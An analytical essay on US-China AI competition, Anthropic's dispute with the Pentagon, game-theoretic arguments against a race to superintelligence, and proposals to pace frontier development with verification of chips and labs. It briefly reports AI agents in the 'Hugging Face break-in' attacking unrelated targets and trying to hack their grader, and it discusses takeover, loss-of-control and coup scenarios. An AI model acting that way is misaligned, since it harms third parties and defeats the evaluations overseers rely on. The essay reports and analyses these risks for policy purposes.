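Amodei made the most careful case for a democratic lead in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written about a week after DeepSeek released R1. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips. American companies would certainly have the chips. If China had them too, he argued, it might pull ahead even from an equal position, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses. If China couldn't get them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a while. Because AI could then help build still better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

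Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and democracies use that time to set rules for AI and repair their software. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, but China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces and sells cheap AI to much of the world.

The full argument for going faster has four premises:

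- Leading in advanced AI brings large and lasting power.
- A Chinese lead would be worse than a democratic one.
- Slower development or stricter rules would lose the lead.
- The added danger of speed is smaller than the danger of losing.

Amodei and Anthropic defend the claims about power and about China, but they don't argue that safety rules would slow democracies enough to lose the lead. That argument comes mainly from the Trump administration and industry lobbyists. Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for American AI exports. It also warns that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent testing, and could make governments reluctant to regulate.

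### Does leading bring lasting power?

Even a few months' lead in AI gives defenders a head start on fixing security flaws. With early access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American systems before anyone had fixed their flaws.

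But this kind of advantage fades as others catch up. Katzke and Futerman point out that if AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the country that develops it first would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage, because others could roughly keep up. Anthropic partly agrees. It thinks a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by adopting them faster, and that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. In such a contest, a month's delay matters little, and power stations and trained workers may matter as much as when models are released.

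Amodei replies that automated AI research could make a short lead last. So far, neither of the worlds described in the 2025 essay has clearly come about. China has about as much computing power as Amodei thought necessary, though it is split among many companies, and Chinese models are still months behind.

### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch, inform on and arrest others, and some of those people refuse or do the job badly. Powerful AI could do much of this work instead. China already uses facial recognition and biometric data to control the population of Xinjiang, and its armed forces have bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, according to Anthropic.

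Anthropic also cites the safety record of Chinese developers. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. When CAISI used a common method of bypassing a model's refusals, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These are good reasons to prefer that the most capable systems not be Chinese.

An American lead is not necessarily a lead for democracy, because it is held by a few companies and whichever government can command them. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, citizens of allied democracies lost access too. Journalists at 404 Media objected to Amodei's essay, writing that they would choose an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one, but that "those aren't really the only choices available to us".

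Supporters of a democratic lead can answer that democracies have courts, elections and a free press to correct abuses. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested some of those checks.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic let the US military use Claude for many purposes, including intelligence analysis and planning, but its contracts ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept the term, and Anthropic refused on February 26. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from the court's opinion. On March 3 Hegseth formally labeled Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove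 Anthropic's products within 180 days.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) affirmed the importance of using AI to defend democracies, but said that in a few cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". Anthropic also thought AI too unreliable for autonomous weapons. According to DW, a Pentagon spokesman replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

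If neither side wanted these uses, the dispute was mostly about who decides. The Pentagon's position has a democratic basis, since voters elect the president but not Anthropic's executives. Anthropic accepts that the military, not a private company, should make operational decisions, but wants to keep the right to exclude broad kinds of use.

The courts have split. In August Judge Rita Lin struck down a parallel designation Hegseth had made under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Lin found the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing it. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the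 prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not let the government blacklist a contractor for openly enforcing its own restrictions.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

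The dispute supports the claim that a Chinese lead would be worse, but it also shows how weak the American protections are. A company publicly refused its own country's defense ministry, sued it and won in one court, which is hard to imagine in China. Yet the company says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A contract also binds only the supplier that signs it, so if another company accepts "any lawful use", only the law limits what the military does with that company's models. Clear laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons would do more to make an American lead democratic than releasing models faster would.

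### Would a month of testing lose the lead?

Suppose American developers are seven months ahead of Chinese ones, the average lead from 2023 to 2025, and a new law requires 30 days of independent testing before the release of any frontier model. The law's effect would depend on what developers do during those 30 days.

If developers can keep working on their next model during the 30 days of testing, every release comes a month later, and their lead in released models falls once, from seven months to six. If they have to stop all development for 30 days with each new model, and they build three a year, they lose three months every year. The seven-month lead would then be gone in 28 months, provided Chinese developers kept up their pace and did no such testing.

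Even the smaller loss may be an overestimate. Chinese developers can't distill a model until they can query it, so a later release also delays their copying. And 30 days is shorter than the six weeks that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, which no law required.

Opponents of regulation can fairly reply that real rules may not stay this simple. A regulator can be short of staff, ask for more documents or take months to decide, and companies may hold back if they don't know what will satisfy it. Lawmakers could deal with much of this by letting a company release its model after 30 days unless the regulator gives a specific reason to object.

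The argument that the American lead is too fragile for such a rule is also weak, whether the lead is hard or easy to copy. If the lead is large and hard to copy, developers have time for a month of testing. If Chinese developers can copy each new model within months, going faster doesn't stop them from catching up, because it also gives them better models to copy. A short lead can still be useful, as the Firefox repairs show, but a month of testing leaves most of it in place.

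AI that speeds up AI research makes the problem harder. If automation made research five times as fast, a new model would take about 36 days instead of six months, and a complete 30-day halt for each model would stretch that to 66 days. A Chinese developer that automated its research seven months later, worked just as fast and never halted would catch up about eight and a half months after automating. China's smaller supply of chips would probably slow it down, but a fixed halt for every model could still erase much of the lead.

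This objection is strong against a badly designed rule but much weaker against testing, because developers could keep working while evaluators examine a model, and a law could reserve full halts for large jumps in ability. Evaluators also have more to check when five months' worth of progress happens in one month.

### The Manhattan Trap

The argument for going faster also depends on the claim that losing the race is more dangerous than hurrying. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman test this claim by accepting the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence and working out what else they imply. They assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this, act rationally and care most about survival.

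For the advantage to be decisive, AI would have to improve so suddenly that rivals couldn't keep up. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons isn't powerless. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing under those conditions creates three great dangers.

One danger of a race is war. If Beijing believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have a reason to attack the data centers or chip factories first, perhaps with a cyberattack or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. In one war game about such a race, the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Better secrecy doesn't remove the danger, because China would have more reason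 to attack if it couldn't keep pace by stealing the work.

Another danger is that the builders could lose control of an AI that could defeat any army, which would be catastrophic. The sudden improvement that makes the advantage decisive would leave them little time to develop and test ways to control the AI.

The remaining danger is to democracy, because the few people in control of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. That would make a coup much easier. The Pentagon and Anthropic could take their dispute to court because neither could overpower the other. But the survival of elections and courts might depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled a superintelligence.

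Katzke and Futerman also show why a government might race anyway. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build a superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. A government that cares only about its own survival will build the system, because a 10% risk is smaller than a 20% risk.

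Small changes reverse that result. Holding back would be safer if an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%. It would also be safer if the American project carried a separate risk of more than about 11% of causing an equally disastrous war, because its total risk would then exceed 20%. The calculation also leaves out people in other countries, who would bear much of the risk of losing control but gain less from an American victory.

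To show that two such governments could still cooperate, Katzke and Futerman assign numbers to the outcomes. If both countries hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table leaves it unclear which country gets the 2, but only this reading fits their explanation.) Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11%, so it can be the better choice even when the rival will probably race.

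Much of the argument depends on these numbers, however. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, each side would hold back only if it thought the other more likely than not to do the same. If winning alone were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the two countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma. People who favor racing often seem to value an American victory that highly. Katzke and Futerman value it at only 2 because the winner would first have to get through the dangers of war, loss of control and concentrated power.

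Katzke and Futerman's argument applies only to a race for a decisive advantage. It mostly doesn't apply to the contest Anthropic describes, which has no finish line, and they accept that the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But anyone who answers the argument this way also gives up the strongest reason for haste, which is that coming second would be fatal. A government can't consistently claim that and also claim that China has no reason to feel threatened.

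That leaves open whether China would hold back. Katzke and Futerman are probably too confident about this, because they treat each government as a single rational actor. Officials can misread a rival or want more than survival, and companies have their own goals. But Katzke and Futerman do establish that the more decisive a lead would be, the more dangerous it is to race for it.

### What each policy needs

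Investing, holding China back and loosening safety rules don't all need the same premises.

| Policy | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Invest more in research, energy and chips | AI brings large benefits, whether or not a lead lasts |
| Hold China back with chip controls | A lead brings real power, a Chinese lead would be worse, and the controls slow China by more than they provoke it |
| Loosen safety rules | A lead brings lasting power, a Chinese lead would be worse, the rules would lose the lead, and losing is more dangerous than hurrying |

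Of the ways to go faster, investment is the easiest to justify, because more electricity and better research would be useful even if China weren't competing. It can still add risk, because more chips can speed up frontier development, but it doesn't require weaker safety tests.

Amodei wrote his essay to defend the policy of holding China back. This policy helps safety only if American developers use some of the time gained to take precautions.

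The argument for loosening safety rules depends on all four premises. If each were 80% likely and they were independent, the chance that all four are true would be only 41%. They aren't independent, but the connection between them doesn't strengthen the case for going faster, because sudden progress that could make a lead last would also make it more dangerous.

### Who decides, and what Americans want

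A democracy's AI policy is democratic only if citizens know roughly what risks the government is taking for them, elected legislators debate those risks in public, and courts and later governments have the power to correct mistakes. Racing makes all three harder. Katzke and Futerman expect a government in a race for superintelligence to work quickly and in secret, without public input. Even now, a few companies hold most of the evidence about the strongest models, and Congress is divided and inactive on AI regulation, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

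Polling suggests that few Americans want to go faster. The AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026, and 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The share who said "too fast" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

Other polls with slightly different wording got similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure. In a YouGov poll (2026) from around the end of May, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly, and only 1% of all adults thought it was advancing too slowly.

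Competing with China also has considerable support. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which slightly under half of adults said competing with China should be "extremely" or "very" important to the government. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say this. But about 80% of all adults gave the same rating to keeping AI under human control, and the parties largely agreed on that.

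These answers don't show how Americans would choose if the goals conflicted, because people rated each one separately and could call all of them very important. Many probably want the United States both to stay ahead of China and to develop AI more slowly. To find out which matters more to them, a pollster would have to ask about a trade-off, such as whether they would give up one month of a seven-month lead to allow a month of independent testing.

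## Slowing down with a lead, and agreeing limits with a rival

A country with a seven-month lead in AI can give up one month of it to test its models for safety. Supporters of doing this across the whole frontier call it *pacing*. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in one country, or worldwide, build AI above a given level of ability. Unlike a pause, pacing allows development to continue. A company can test for longer, or limit the computing power it uses for research, while still selling its existing models.

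In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. IFP later put the number of signatories above 1,300. They believe their companies are close to automating AI research and that this would be dangerous, so they want governments to be able to slow it down.

### Amodei's plan

Six weeks later Amodei, the head of one of those companies, agreed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models increasingly help build their successors. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of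 agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. Today's models do show those dangers, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

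1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators. The second step requires government help, because competitors that agree among themselves to slow down may violate antitrust law.

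In a second essay, in November, Amodei outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, and provide for pacing frontier development more generally. In June he had proposed independent testing and a government power to block a model's release. The November outline goes further by limiting how fast companies develop unreleased models.

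The Trump administration has accepted much less. On September 29, the president and six AI companies signed an accord that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord therefore supports part of Amodei's first step but does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

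### Objections in the United States

In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei also rejects a moratorium, so the disagreement is about how much the United States can slow down without losing its lead.

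Other critics accept the danger but distrust the AI companies that warn of it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is likely to produce bad outcomes, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown designed by the industry could protect whichever company is ahead when it starts, which is a good reason to have legislators set the pace.

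In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) thinks the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

Leicht (2026) makes the most practical complaint in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, supporting the general idea but writing that "no one knows what that means". Each obvious way to slow AI development has a flaw. A cap on the computing power used in a training run is fairly easy to check, but developers can get around it by finding better algorithms. A limit on a model's abilities addresses the danger more directly, but it depends on tests that may miss what the model can do.

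### How long a lead would last

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that whether the United States can safely slow down depends on how the gap with China would change if American companies slowed. Most people in the debate judge this by today's gap. A small lead could last a long time if Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, but without that dependence even a larger lead could vanish quickly.

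A simple calculation makes this clearer. Suppose the leader is G months ahead and stops improving its models. Let r be the rival's speed as a fraction of the frontier's old pace, so that at r = 1 the rival makes as much progress in a month as the leader used to. The lead then shrinks by r months every month and is gone after G/r months. If the leader keeps going at half its old pace, the lead shrinks by only r − 0.5 each month. With a lead of seven months, the results are:

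| Rival's speed (r) | Lead lasts, if the leader stops | Lead lasts, if the leader goes at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.7 months | 7 months |
| 1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 0.75 | 9.3 months | 28 months |
| 0.5 | 14 months | indefinitely |

The US could slow down briefly and keep its lead anywhere in this range. Abu Baker (2026) argues in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* that American companies could stop for a month without risking the lead. A reply to that post uses Epoch AI's index to estimate the current gap. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, scored 162. An American model had first exceeded that score six months earlier, on April 23.

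The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is much harder to get this way. A complete 12-month stop would use up a seven-month lead unless r were below 0.58, and a 24-month stop would do so unless r were below 0.29. The leader may also want to keep part of its lead, for example so that defenders have three months to repair software before a rival's model can attack it. With the remaining four months of lead, it could stop for four months at r = 1 or eight months at r = 0.5.

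### What sets the rival's speed

The gap averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025 and didn't grow steadily, so Chinese developers must have roughly kept pace with the frontier. That suggests an r of about 1, but they kept that pace with help from the United States. tilmanr and Schaeffer distinguish the capabilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from America through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes. They single out distillation because it may matter a great deal and is comparatively easy to prevent.

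Lifland and colleagues expect a slowdown in the United States to slow China as well, because Chinese developers would have less to copy if American models stopped improving. The effect would be gradual, since a developer seven months behind can still learn from the better models that already exist. Suppose half of China's speed doesn't depend on American models and the other half shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap. Then r would fall from 1 toward 0.5, and the lead would last 9.7 months. The 50–50 split is only an illustration, because the evidence doesn't show how much of China's progress comes from distillation.

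A rival's pace also depends on its access to chips. In Senate testimony, Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS quotes Wang Qi of Tencent calling limited computing resources "the most severe problem", and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng saying that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power for the same results. Moonshot AI forecast that losing its overseas compute would double the time between its releases, which implies an r of about 0.5 for that company. Selling China more chips would push r back up and leave the US less time to slow down. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) interprets the January decision on H200s as a sign that Washington is willing to replace strict exclusion with "managed access".

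Theft works differently because it reduces G. If spies copied the weights of the best American model, most of the seven-month lead would disappear immediately, whatever the value of r. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) warns that the leading laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against attacks by a state, and counts the time to fix this as a benefit of pacing. Parrack also thinks a steadier pace might slow progress only slightly overall, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

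Parrack mainly argues that the most important American lead is in computing power, which a few months of slower research would barely affect. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. That is enough for the American laboratory to do research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models. The United States could therefore lose its lead in models and still regain it. It could also run far more copies of its models than China could. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China for everything else.

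This argument is good, but its numbers are favorable to the United States. The shares in EPIC and IDEAS imply a ratio of about seven to one, and chips rented abroad reduce it further. China could also pool its compute, and four companies the size of Parrack's Chinese laboratory would together have more than the American one. If a Chinese laboratory automated its research during an American stop, r could rise well above 1. A range of 0.5 to 1 seems reasonable for the first few months of a slowdown, but nobody has measured r and it could lie outside that range.

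### What an agreement would have to limit

A slowdown that lasts longer than the US lead would need China's participation. The two countries would have to limit the largest training runs and probably the compute they use for automated AI research, since research could otherwise continue through many smaller experiments. They would also need a rule on publishing the weights of dangerous models, because inspectors can't recall copies once the weights are published.

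The United States and China would disagree about where to set the limits. A freeze at today's levels would keep China about seven months behind while it lasted. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling China to get a mutual one. A common ceiling would be fairer, since China could catch up to it, but the United States would then give up its lead in models. Chip controls add to the difficulty. Amodei wants to keep them while negotiating, which makes sense because they keep r low if the talks fail, but relaxing them is one of the few things Washington could offer that Beijing badly wants.

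Each side would gain from cheating in proportion to its speed and the time it went undetected. If both countries agreed to stop but China secretly continued at half the old frontier pace, China would erase a seven-month lead in 14 months. If an American company secretly continued at full speed, its lead would grow to 13 months in half a year. Inspectors who caught every violation within three months would limit these gains to one and a half months for China and three for the American company. But if automation made research five times as fast, an American cheater could make 15 months of progress in those three months, so inspectors would have to work much faster.

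### Checking chips and data centers

Large numbers of chips are hard to hide. A hundred thousand of them draw about 100 megawatts, plus power for cooling, and satellites can photograph the buildings and substations. A site with 10,000 chips is much easier to disguise as an ordinary factory.

Inspectors could also check where chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have security mechanisms, which may include regular location checks by contacting a server, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Such a check can use response time, because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers within two thousandths of a second, the signal can have traveled at most 600 kilometers there and back, so the chip must be within 300 kilometers of the server. A slow answer proves little, because the network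 may have caused the delay.

Knowing a chip's location doesn't reveal whether it is training a new model or answering users. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights in their memory. Developers would later have to show inspectors a training history that reproduces those fingerprints. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one of the 10,000.

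This works only for chips that inspectors know about. A register based on legal sales would miss the many chips smuggled into China. Both countries would also worry that inspections could expose secrets, and China has particular reason to distrust tracking devices designed in America. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in the H20 chip.

Evaluators embedded in AI companies could catch some of what the hardware checks miss. Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down and compares them with the supervisors that regulators place in banks. China would have to accept similar access to its own laboratories, a much larger concession than letting inspectors count chips.

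### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments are at a much earlier stage. Before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the Center for American Progress urged them to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, though it didn't expect a treaty. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade talks shortly before the visit, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

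Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists two results on AI, a regular dialogue about its risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House published nearly the same text on AI, but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and promised the next exchange "by" rather than "in" November.

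The summit's published results include no inspections and no limits on training, computing power or releases. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

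On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the talks had not begun, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

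The channel could still be useful. If runaway agents like those in the Hugging Face case broke into a Chinese power company, an early warning could keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an American attack. IFP recommends that Washington also use the dialogue to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare verification measures.

### The Chinese view of American slowdown talk

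Chinese commentators saw Amodei's essay as a new way to hold China back. Qi's article appeared in the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, four days after the essay. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua told Qi that American companies were nervous about China's rapid progress and that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Responding to the slowdown debate, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance.

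The suspicion has a basis. Amodei wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation along with the slowdown because, as the calculation above shows, the United States can slow down for longer if China also slows. To Beijing that looks like a plan to preserve the American lead, and it partly is. But Ma's prediction was wrong, because Anthropic delayed its next model in November without any promise from China or from its American competitors. The safety concern is also genuine, since OpenAI had already stopped some of its own training in August.

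### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage instead of trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that no great power would let a rival gain total dominance through AI. Each could sabotage the other's project, so neither could safely try. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A threatened state would begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs. If those failed, it could attack power plants or data centers. To limit the conflict, they recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building large data centers far from cities.

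Later that month, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a state would have to strike first, based on its own estimate of how close its rival was to superintelligence. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), the forecaster Peter Wildeford doubted that states could see each other's progress clearly enough or count on sabotage to stop it.

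Outsiders still can't tell how strong the unreleased American models are, which supports the doubts about visibility. Sabotage may also only delay a project if copies of the weights survive elsewhere. As a policy, MAIM could therefore cause the war it is meant to prevent. It is more convincing as a description of a danger that exists whether or not anyone adopts the policy. That danger gives both governments a reason to accept inspections, because a country that can prove it isn't close to superintelligence is less likely to have its data centers attacked.

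### What Europe could do

Europe has too little computing power to slow frontier AI development much by limiting its own, but it could help verify that other countries are limiting theirs. ASML knows where it has delivered its lithography machines, which would help inspectors estimate how many advanced chips a country can make. Britain's AI Security Institute has already worked alongside its American counterpart to test Chinese models, and IFP recommends that countries with such institutes jointly develop the technical capacity for verification.

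European countries would also have to join any slowdown among democracies, or companies could move their training to European data centers. China might accept European inspectors more readily than American ones, though Dutch cooperation with US export restrictions will make it doubt the Europeans' neutrality.

### Slowing down alone, nationally or together

Restraint by one company, by all American companies and by both countries depends on different conditions.

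| Who slows down | What has to be true | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Its lead over domestic rivals is longer than the delay, or they slow down too | Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks |
| All American companies | A rule binds all of them, the lead over China outlasts the slowdown, and spies can't copy the best models | Proposals and a voluntary accord |
| The United States and China | Both prefer shared limits to racing, and each can detect cheating before it pays | A dialogue and a planned incident channel |

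A single company can slow down immediately but not for long, because its American rivals are close behind. A national rule would remove that pressure without requiring trust in Beijing. If r is between 0.5 and 1, the rule could include a complete stop of several months or a longer period at reduced speed. Only a joint agreement could safely provide a delay of a year or two when r is near 1, but it requires inspections that neither government has yet accepted.

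The United States could start with domestic regulation and then try to extend it internationally, as Lifland and colleagues suggest. A binding American slowdown would give Beijing better evidence of American intentions than an essay can, and evaluators working inside American laboratories could develop methods that inspectors would later need in both countries. If China still refused to agree to limits, Washington could watch how fast Chinese models improved and end the slowdown before the United States lost its lead.
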